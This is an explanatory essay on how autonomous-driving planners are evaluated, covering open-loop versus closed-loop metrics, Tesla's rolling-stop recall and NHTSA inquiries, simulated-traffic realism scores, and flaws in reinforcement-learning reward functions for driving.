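For several years the most common test of learned planners was nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real streets. Researchers used it to measure how far a planned path strays from the human driver's over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path would hit another road user. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network that used no cameras or laser scanner. It planned from the car's past path, speed and similar readings, and its average distance error was about 20 per cent lower than that of systems with cameras.

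The past path came from a human driver, so it may have revealed part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it from the input. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's speed, acceleration and rotation, and whether the route goes left, right or straight on. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two elaborate systems that use cameras to find other road users and map the road before planning. They also introduced a measure, the share of planned paths that hit a kerb.

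| Model | Cameras | Distance from human path | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD, planner given the car's own motion | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, planner given the car's own motion | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, not given the car's own motion | Yes | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

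On the two standard measures, a system that cannot see the road did about as well as the best camera systems. The main reason is that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9 per cent of the data, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. The copycat shortcut therefore affects the test as well as the training.

Li and colleagues then fed VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but the distance between its planned path and the human driver's grew only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent. When they restored the images and halved the speed reading, the distance grew to 3.19 metres. VAD's plans depended mostly on its speed reading.

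Improving one of these measures alone can make another worse. UniAD has an optional last step that moves the planned path away from other road users. In Li and colleagues' test, this step cut collisions from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised kerb hits from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The result fits the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because the step accounted for other road users but not the edge of the road. The kerb measure also has a gap. When the researchers told VAD that its speed was zero, it planned to stay almost still and hit fewer kerbs than it did with the correct speed.

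*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing and attributes its problems to the choice of recordings and metrics. Results from a later benchmark, Bench2Drive, partly support this. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and has recordings for open-loop tests and 220 short closed-loop routes, each with a dangerous situation. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for both. Zhai and colleagues' camera-free network completed none of the routes, and its average distance error on the recordings was 3.64 metres, compared with 0.62 to 1.96 metres for the other systems. On these harder recordings, distance from the expert's path was enough to distinguish the camera-free network from the others.

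Prediction error was much less useful for ranking the systems that used camera images. UniAD had an error of 0.73 metres and completed 16 per cent of the routes, while iPad had a larger error, 0.97 metres, but completed 36 per cent.

### Longer routes and an uncertainty-weighted metric

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) returned to the 2018 question under harder conditions in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 82 variants of one system, TransFuser, with different image networks, sensors and amounts of training. The models drove 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They were graded by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction.

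The correlations were weaker than in 2018. The left, right or straight measure fell from 0.65 to 0.22, and the measure based on a tenth of the expert's angle fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The best existing metric reached only about 0.61. Aich and colleagues attribute the higher 2018 figures to the simple test conditions. This comparison is not enough to confirm their explanation, because the two studies also used different models and different measures of success.

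Aich and colleagues suspected that cars fail mostly in situations where the model is unsure, so they gave errors in those situations more weight. To measure uncertainty, they switched off random parts of the network, repeated this several times for the same moment, and calculated how much the plans varied. In its simplest form the metric is

weighted error = average over all moments of u^γ × error

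where u is the variance of the plans and γ sets how strongly it counts. The full version adds several such averages together, with tuned weights. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead of one network with parts switched off.

The two cars from the first section show how this can help. Suppose γ is 1, and for both cars u is 1 at the one moment in 100 when Car A fails to brake and 0.01 at every other moment. Car A's 2-metre miss then gives a weighted error of 0.020, and Car B's constant 30 centimetres gives 0.006, so the metric correctly ranks Car B higher. But if Car A's model is as confident when it fails to brake as at any other time, its u stays at 0.01 and its weighted error falls to 0.0002. The metric then ranks Car A far ahead, because it gives a mistake extra weight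 only when the model is uncertain.

Some of the 82 models were existing networks with 10 to 30 per cent of their units switched off during the test. This widened the range of quality among the models, which makes a correlation easier to find with any metric. The team also drove small robot vehicles in the real world. The weighted metric did best on short staged tests, but on longer outdoor routes the plain average error correlated better with the driving score.

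### How the NAVSIM score works

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that largely gives up on distance from the human path. A model receives one moment from a real recording and plans the next four seconds. Software moves a simulated car along the plan while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, and then scores the result:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

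NC stands for "no at-fault collision", and DAC for "drivable area compliance", which means the car stays on the road surface. TTC, or time to collision, means the car is never about to hit something if everyone keeps moving as they are. EP, or ego progress, is how far the car gets along the route, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is comfort, which limits hard acceleration and jerky movement.

Collisions and leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero because their terms are multiplied, whereas discomfort only deducts points. Suppose a plan is safe and comfortable and makes 80 per cent of the possible progress. It scores (5 + 4 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. If it is uncomfortable, it loses 2 of the 12 points and scores 0.75. If it causes a collision, NC is normally 0, which makes the whole score 0. If NC had instead been added with a weight of 5, a plan that made full progress and was comfortable but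 hit the back of a lorry would still have earned 7 points out of 17.

This protection applies within a single scene, but the benchmark averages over about 12,000 scenes, so gains in some can offset losses in others. If a model that scores 0.92 in every scene starts crashing in one out of 100, it can restore its average score by making about 2 percentage points more progress in the rest.

The other road users cannot react to the planned car, so the test can make a plan look more dangerous or safer than it is. A recorded car may run into a planned car that has stopped, so NAVSIM does not count some collisions of this kind. A plan that cuts in front of another car may look safe because that car carries on as it did in the recording, when nobody cut in. *NAVSIM* uses traffic that cannot react because this makes the test fast and easy to repeat on real recordings.

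### Eight systems on two benchmarks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Eight systems had complete figures. Like the score in Aich and colleagues' study, Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

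| System | NAVSIM score (rank) | Driving score (rank) | Squared rank difference | Collision term | Progress term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) | 1 | 98.6 | 91.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) | 1 | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) | 4 | 99.5 | 84.3 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) | 1 | 98.3 | 82.3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) | 1 | 98.1 | 81.8 |
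| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) | 0 | 98.5 | 81.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) | 0 | 98.3 | 78.7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) | 0 | 97.8 | 78.8 |

Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the systems and ignores the size of the gaps. With n systems and a rank difference of d for each, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/504, or about 0.90. The progress term alone gives 0.83 and the collision term alone gives 0.45.

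For displacement error, Wang and colleagues used a different group of seven systems. UniAD had the lowest error and the second-lowest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give a sum of squared rank differences of 64, which makes the correlation about −0.14. The correlation should be negative if lower error goes with a higher driving score, but with seven systems neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

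SafeDrive scores best of the eight systems on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a trade-off between safety and progress. They say SafeDrive drives so cautiously that Bench2Drive penalises it for being slow, and that NAVSIM has no such penalty.

Their own data make this explanation doubtful. Bench2Drive has two sets of rules. The stricter set multiplies the driving score by 0.70 each time a car drives too slowly, which lowers Hydra-NeXt's score from 73.86 to 65.89. The scores for the eight systems come from the other set, which reports speed separately and allows more time. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two systems that overtook it in the rankings.

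SafeDrive beats both of them on every NAVSIM term that differs noticeably between the systems, and DriveSuprim likewise beats SparseDriveV2. Any formula that gives more credit for higher terms therefore ranks these pairs in the same order as NAVSIM, whatever its weights. On these eight systems, no such formula can exceed a correlation of 0.90. Wang and colleagues found this by trying alternatives, including multiplying NC, DAC and EP, which also gave 0.90. A better predictor would need to measure something that NAVSIM leaves out.

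The closed-loop score is also a proxy, and parts of it are odd. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route gets 60 points, and so does a car that drives faultlessly and stops safely after 60 per cent of the route. Under the stricter rules, two episodes of slow driving reduce the score by 51 per cent, slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Because NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are both proxies, good agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with real crash rates would be.

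All eight systems score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which leaves little to rank, so its correlation of 0.45 doesn't mean that avoiding collisions hardly matters. The gap between SparseDriveV2 and VADv2 is roughly 24 scenes out of 12,000. Newer systems also score near the ceiling. *Driving on Registers* (2026), for example, reports a collision term of 99.1. Removing SafeDrive alone raises the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

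With only eight systems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.98, by a standard approximation. The intervals for the progress and collision terms overlap so much that it is unclear which is the better predictor. Most of the driving scores also come from single runs, and Wang and colleagues note that the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. SafeDrive finished only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt, a gap not much larger than that variation.

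The iPad system was not in the sample, so it provides a small check. It scored 91.7 on NAVSIM, just above SafeDrive, and 65.02 in closed-loop driving, just below SafeDrive. Adding it as a ninth system lowers the correlation between the two scores from 0.90 to 0.83. Its progress term is also high, at 88.0, and including it lowers the correlation between progress and closed-loop driving from 0.83 to 0.77. This counts against the idea that progress is what carries over to closed-loop driving.

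iPad uses a network to choose between candidate plans, and its developers trained that network to predict the result of the NAVSIM formula. Under Goodhart's law, we would expect a high NAVSIM score and a less impressive result elsewhere, and iPad's results fit that pattern. But one system is not enough to establish the cause. The developers also trained iPad separately for each benchmark, on real recordings for NAVSIM and on simulated ones for Bench2Drive, so the two scores come from different networks with the same design.

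### Waymo's case for prediction error

The strongest evidence for open-loop metrics comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. They kept the design and loss function the same and varied the model size, number of examples and computing power. As computing power increased, the prediction loss fell along a smooth curve, and so did the average distance from the human path.

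They then had the models drive in 30-second simulated scenarios, where some of the other road users followed recordings and others reacted. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve:

failures = a × C^b + K

Here C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and K is a floor that more computing power does not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because those studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective.

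The definition of failure makes this result less independent of prediction error than it looks. A scenario counts as failed if the model causes a collision, or if it travels significantly farther or less far than the human driver did. The last two conditions measure difference from the human, so a model that imitates better will meet them less often almost by definition. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) helps because it reports collisions separately. Within one family of models, it found that both prediction losses and closed-loop collisions fell as the training data grew.

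*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop error fell smoothly as training data increased, with a correlation of −0.963 on logarithmic scales, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving with it. Codevilla's work on cars that stay stopped had already found something similar.

Even where the two curves fall together, it may be because more computing power improves both prediction and driving. A developer who lowers the loss in some other way, such as giving the network the car's past positions, may not get the same improvement in driving.

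### When the ranking breaks down

Wang and colleagues describe the Waymo study as showing that the link between loss and failures does not hold across different designs. Waymo did not test that; it suggested that differences in design might explain other people's results. A more recent experiment shows that the link can fail to hold even when the design stays the same.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) compares two versions of one network design. One learned only from recordings, while the other also practised in simulation, where it had to recover from its own errors. When each version planned once and followed that plan for six seconds on nuScenes, their collision rates were almost the same, at 2.98 per cent for the first and 2.91 per cent for the second. When they replanned every second, which a real car would do at least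 as often, the rates were 2.74 and 2.00 per cent, so the simulation-trained version's rate was 27 per cent lower. The two versions stayed equally close to the human path throughout, so distance from that path could not distinguish them, even when it was measured during closed-loop driving.

Waymo's study came out differently because its larger models were better at the whole task, so almost any reasonable measure would have ranked them correctly. Practice in simulation improved one skill, recovery from mistakes, and this had almost no effect on average distance. Displacement error is therefore most reliable when a change makes a model better at everything, and least reliable when a change targets rare or dangerous moments, as most safety work does.

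A metric can correctly show that a change is an improvement but misstate its size. *DriveMind* (2026) added a component that tracks the system's estimate of the scene. The component raised the NAVSIM score from 78.2 to 81.0 and produced a substantially larger gain on Bench2Drive, where committing to a plan too early has consequences later in the route. Someone looking only at NAVSIM might have decided that the component was not worth including.

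Distance from the human path is also a flawed measure because there is often more than one good way to drive, and no choice of recordings can fix this. If the human waited behind a parked van and the model safely goes round it, the model receives a large error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop results disagree, and treats good scores on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive as "different claims".

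The second version of NAVSIM is designed to close part of the gap without a full simulator. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a two-stage test in which the artificial camera images in the second stage depend on what the model did in the first. The model therefore has to continue from positions the human driver never reached, much as in Codevilla's side-camera test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that its scores correlate strongly with those from a closed-loop simulator, especially for learned planners.

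The new version also scores more kinds of behaviour, including whether the car obeys traffic lights and keeps to its lane. But it cancels a penalty whenever the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This is sensible if the human crossed a line to get past a broken-down lorry, but it also means a car can run a red light without losing points if the human did too.

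## Rolling stops: when human driving is itself the problem

ChauffeurNet drove badly partly because it copied human drivers imperfectly. Even a perfect copy would break traffic rules, because people often do. At a stop sign, for example, many drivers slow down, look around and roll on without stopping. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could make them do the same.

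### The recalled function

The cars had Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. Tesla described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator: a "rolling stop" function let a car pass through an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h).

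The function worked only when seven conditions were met. The owner had to have switched it on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. It had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

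Tesla does not say in the filing how it built the function, but the details suggest that engineers set it by hand. It had a switch in the settings menu and a fixed list of conditions. Its top speed of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres a second, a round number that an engineer might choose but a network would be unlikely to learn from recordings. The rolling stops therefore seem to have come from engineers deciding that the car should do what many people do, rather than from a network learning it from human drivers.

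Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020 to a limited group of early users. It met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and planned to disable the function with an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues".

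Musk had a point, since the cars rolled slowly and only through junctions that seemed empty. But two of the conditions depended on what the car had detected. If a parked van hid a cyclist, the car could treat the junction as clear. A full stop gives the car more time to notice the cyclist, so it helps most when the car missed something at first. The lack of known crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because the filing doesn't include how far the cars drove or how many junctions they rolled through.

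The rolling car would score better on displacement error. Suppose the human in a recording rolls through at a steady 2.5 metres a second, while the software stops for two seconds. The human gets 5 metres ahead in that time, and the gap remains if both then drive on at the same speed. The software's error is then more than 16 times Car B's constant 30 centimetres, even though only the software obeyed the law.

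### Learning to stop from people who don't

In 2023 Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD, which relied much more on imitation. According to InsideEVs, he said that the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and that the system learned from video recorded by Tesla's cars. Notebookcheck reported that he also said very few people come to a complete stop. If he is right, most recordings of drivers at stop signs show rolling stops, the behaviour for which Tesla had just issued a recall.

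Tesla responded by choosing the recordings carefully. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which Shroff, who worked on the project, explains, "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Someone still has to decide what counts as handling a stop sign well. A reviewer could easily accept a rolling stop at an empty junction because it looks smooth and ends without incident, but rejecting every rolling stop may leave few examples.

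A learned habit is also harder to remove. Tesla could switch off the 2020 function with one update, but a network has no separate setting for rolling stops. The company would have to change the training examples, add a penalty for failing to stop, or write a rule that overrides the network. Teslarati reported that Isaacson also described a US regulatory study of whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

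Incomplete stops continued to be a problem after the 2022 recall. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and the problems listed in the recall notice included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 the company released a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Electrek reported that within a day people had seen it roll through stop signs and drive more than 15 mph over the speed limit. NHTSA then asked Tesla for information about the mode (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*).

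Neither case shows that the cars learned the behaviour from people. The 2023 recall came before version 12, and Tesla may have deliberately made the "Mad Max" mode less strict.

### The inquiry into traffic violations

NHTSA opened a wider inquiry on 7 October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most reports, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle.

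By 3 December the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a federal reporting order and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for records of each incident and for the distance driven each month with FSD switched on. Without that distance, the 80 reports can't show whether the software breaks traffic laws more or less often than people do.

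NHTSA later extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026, according to CBT News' *Tesla gets extension in federal probe of Full Self-Driving violations*. As of 2 September 2026, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's Chinese-language article *288万辆特斯拉被调查*.

In a separate case, NHTSA opened a file on 9 October 2026 about a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, in a fleet the agency estimates at 1,000 vehicles. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

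The software may have learned to speed past schools from human drivers, who do it too. Copying is a poor explanation for some of the red-light cases, because at least some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving into the junction, which few human drivers do. The inquiry is evidence that the software breaks traffic laws, but not that imitation is the cause, since NHTSA's documents do not attribute any of the violations to training on human driving.

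FSD requires a driver who is ready to take over, and the regulator, NHTSA, especially wants to know whether an unexpected manoeuvre leaves that driver enough time to respond. A driver whose car is waiting at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off. Other drivers also rely on such expectations, which is the main argument for making self-driving cars behave like people.

### Why it helps to drive like other people

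Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, a gap of about 14 metres. The car in front brakes hard for a child in the road. The driver behind has also seen the child and starts braking 0.7 seconds later. If both cars brake equally hard, the second uses up about 10 metres of the gap and stops with about 4 metres to spare.

Suppose the front car brakes just as hard for a shadow. The driver behind sees no reason to brake and takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering about 21 metres, so the gap is 7 metres too short. If each car needs 14 metres to stop once it starts braking, the second hits the first at about 35 km/h. The front car braked well and hit nothing, but its unnecessary braking contributed to the crash.

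Comparing the car with a human driver would catch this mistake, because a person would not have braked there. A collision score can miss it if the score excludes some collisions with a stopped car, as NAVSIM's does. Displacement error therefore contains some safety information that such a score lacks.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse, a researcher who works on simulated driving, defines human-likeness as "blending in", meaning that a driving system's behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. Cornelisse assumes that a system that blends in will coordinate better with people on real roads, which is plausible but not presented as a result.

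A car can be predictable without driving like the average person. One that signals earlier and brakes more gently than most people may be easier to predict than they are. A full stop at a stop sign may be uncommon, but the sign gives everyone a reason to expect it. The main risk is that a driver who meant to roll through will bump into the stopped car from behind.

The argument gives little support to Tesla's rolling-stop function, which worked only when the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, so there was hardly anyone to surprise. Driving like a human is much more useful when a car joins a busy road or meets an oncoming car on a narrow street, because each driver has to guess what the other will do.

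### Simulated traffic

For the simulated cars used to test a robotaxi, driving like a person can be close to the real goal. To test whether the robotaxi can cope with drivers who roll through stop signs, a developer needs simulated drivers who do so about as often as real ones. If every simulated car stops completely, the robotaxi may pass without ever encountering a rolling stop.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark released in 2023, scores how realistic such simulated road users are. As Cornelisse explains, the software being tested controls the road users in 32 simulated runs of a recorded scene. The benchmark measures features of their movement, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. For each road user and feature, it pools the values from every moment of all 32 runs into a histogram, which shows how often each range of values occurred.

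It then looks up what the real person did. If the human was travelling at 2 metres a second at some moment, and 30 per cent of the simulated values fall in the same range, the likelihood for that moment is 0.3. The benchmark averages these likelihoods over time and road users, and combines nine such averages:

realism score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₉m₉

Each m is the average likelihood for one feature, and each w is its fixed weight. Collisions and leaving the road have weights of 0.25 each, while the measures of speed and acceleration together have 0.20.

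The benchmark's designers left displacement error out of the score because it penalises good alternatives to the recorded path. Cornelisse points out that the benchmark still compares each road user with a single recording, so it has some of the same fault.

Pooling all the moments also discards their order. If one simulated car stops at the line and another stops in the middle of the junction, but both spend the same time at each speed, their speed histograms are identical and the speed term cannot distinguish them. Pooling also means that an exact copy of the human does not score 1, because a car that slows down and speeds up has values in several ranges, so no single range has a likelihood of 1. On recordings without collisions or off-road events, Cornelisse found that 32 exact copies of the human path scored 0.820 and random driving scored 0.454.

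### Is a higher realism score always better?

For collisions and leaving the road, the benchmark records only whether the event happened at least once in a run. Cornelisse tested the effect by adding artificial collisions to the 32 exact copies. One collision in every run reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57, the full 0.25 that the collision term can contribute. Collisions at every moment of a single run barely changed the score because the other 31 runs were still clean, so the loss should be about 0.25/32, or 0.008.

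Errors in the recordings cause a more serious problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenarios, 4.2 per cent of the human trajectories appeared to include a collision and 16.3 per cent appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, since the recordings are of ordinary driving. When a recording contains a false collision, simulated road users score higher if they collide too.

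Cornelisse then compared two imaginary drivers. One reproduced the recordings exactly, including the apparent collisions. The other followed the same paths but had every collision and off-road event erased, and it scored 0.72, far below the exact copy. Cornelisse calculates that this score would rank 35th out of 36 on the current leaderboard. The ranking is approximate because the experiment used training scenarios, and scores vary between sets of scenarios. On the 2024 leaderboard, the same score would rank in the middle or lower.

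A test of simulated traffic can reasonably give a flawless driver a low score, because real drivers do crash and traffic without human errors would be too easy for the robotaxi. But real crashes are far too rare to occur in one of every 24 ordinary trajectories, as they seem to in the recordings. Software that matched the recordings perfectly would therefore produce much more dangerous traffic than real roads have.

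Cornelisse concludes that there is no clear point at which a system is human-like enough, and that beyond some level a higher score reflects labelling errors rather than better imitation. Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and leaving the road as hard limits in ordinary driving, and measuring human-likeness separately. This suits a car that will carry passengers, but a developer of simulated traffic might want an adjustable rate of mistakes, including some crashes. The benchmark's designers presented it as a way to match the distribution of human behaviour, not as a test of cars for the road.

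*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports realism separately from success rate, the share of trips in which a car gets close enough to its destination in time. The researchers trained a system on recordings from Boston, then let it practise in a simulator built from maps of Singapore and penalised it for drifting too far from its original human-like behaviour. Its success rate in Singapore scenarios rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent, and its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

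Both measures improved over the original system, but no single version was best on both, so the researchers kept several with different balances between success and realism. Someone building simulated traffic could reasonably choose the most realistic version. The realism score is a poor basis for choosing robotaxi software, however, because that choice should give more weight to success and also count collisions, which the success rate leaves out.

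## Rewards for learning to drive: scores that prefer a crash to staying parked

A developer can train driving software with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores its actions, instead of training it to copy people. ChauffeurNet added a penalty for collisions to imitation, but in reinforcement learning the score can be all the software learns from.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reward functions to train driving systems. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than staying parked. Some newer systems learn to drive with no human data, and one averaged 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Their reward functions still fail some of the same tests, so a failed test does not by itself mean that the trained car will drive badly.

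### Eight checks for a reward function

The review covered every paper on the subject that Knox and colleagues found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that focus on driving. They studied ten papers in detail, and for nine they had to ask the researchers for information that the papers left out. They also developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

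| Check | What goes wrong | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The car earns points for habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 papers reward habits |
| 2. Wrong preference | A drive that people agree is worse gets a higher total | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Driving beats parking even at a very high crash rate | 9 of 9 reward functions |
| 4. Loophole | The car learns bad behaviour because it earns points | One example: a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
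| 5. Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the total | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms charge for the same thing, such as crash damage and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the points until the trained car looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details that define the task | 9 of 10 papers |

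Choosing reward points by trial and error is a warning sign because the final points may suit only the learning program and situations the designers used for tuning. It also obscures what the car should achieve, because the designers are now looking for points that produce a car they like.

### Points for good habits

The habits that earned points included staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes and steering straight. These usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

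Designers add such points because a car that earns points only on arrival may crash thousands of times before it earns any, and until then it has little to learn from. Adding these hints is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers and found reward shaping in eight. None of the eight explained which points were hints and which measured what the designers wanted.

Real outcomes can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that, with the right weights, avoiding the collision would count for far more than saving the fuel, so the car would still accelerate. Lane-keeping has no value in itself, whatever its weight, so a car gains nothing by giving up safety for it.

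Even progress, an obvious thing to reward, is hard to score. Suppose one taxi always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but most commuters would choose the second.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

A reward function that gives points for progress can score a crash above staying parked, because the car keeps the points it earned before crashing. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 10 for a crash. On a 30-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway ends with 15 − 10 = 5 points, while a parked car ends with 0.

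Penalizing lost time can have a similar effect. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe how a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by driving into it than by waiting. If the car loses 0.1 points for each second of waiting and 10 points for a crash, waiting more than 100 seconds loses more points than crashing. They also found many reward functions that gave every collision the same penalty, whether the car bumped something at walking pace or hit a pedestrian at speed.

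### The indifference point

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but they still allowed far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues showed this with the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average total reward.

If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, then a car that crashes once every C kilometres averages zero, the same as a parked car, because each crash cancels the C points earned since the last one. When C is 10, any car that averages more than 10 kilometres between crashes scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

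For other reward functions, the general equation is

p × S + (1 − p) × K = P

where S is the total for a completed trip, K the total for a crash halfway, P the total for staying parked, and p the share of trips that the car completes. On a 10-kilometre trip with C = 10, S is 10, K is 5 − 10 = −5 and P is 0, which makes p one third. One completed trip and two crashes cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres, so the answer is again one crash every 10 kilometres. On the 30-kilometre trip the equation has no valid solution, because the car would beat a parked one even if it crashed halfway every time.

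US drivers cover about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to a figure cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025). A reward function that gives 1 point per kilometre would have to subtract 829,000 points for a crash to set the same standard.

Knox and colleagues used a much lower standard for comparison, a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. They roughly estimated this driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, driving scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

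Even when the penalty for a crash is only 10 points, the car scores higher by avoiding one, so training will reduce crashes as long as driving safely doesn't slow progress much. The indifference point therefore can't be used to predict how often a trained car will crash. The low penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. Suppose each training drive lasts an hour and continues after a crash. Driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 earns 10 extra points, so the car scores higher at 60 if the added speed causes fewer than one extra crash an hour.

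### Why designers keep the penalty small

A large penalty for crashing can teach a car never to move. An untrained car crashes constantly, so the easiest way for it to improve its total score is to stand still, which gives it no practice at driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem with how the car learns, and that the definition of good driving should not change to suit a beginner. A developer could start with software that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and gradually raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The car would still finish training with the right reward function. They did not test this, and listed a practical demonstration as future work.

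Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, kept the penalty small for the reason given in the objection. Their system learns among other simulated traffic in CARLA, and its reward at each step is

reward = percentage of the route just completed × penalty factors − T

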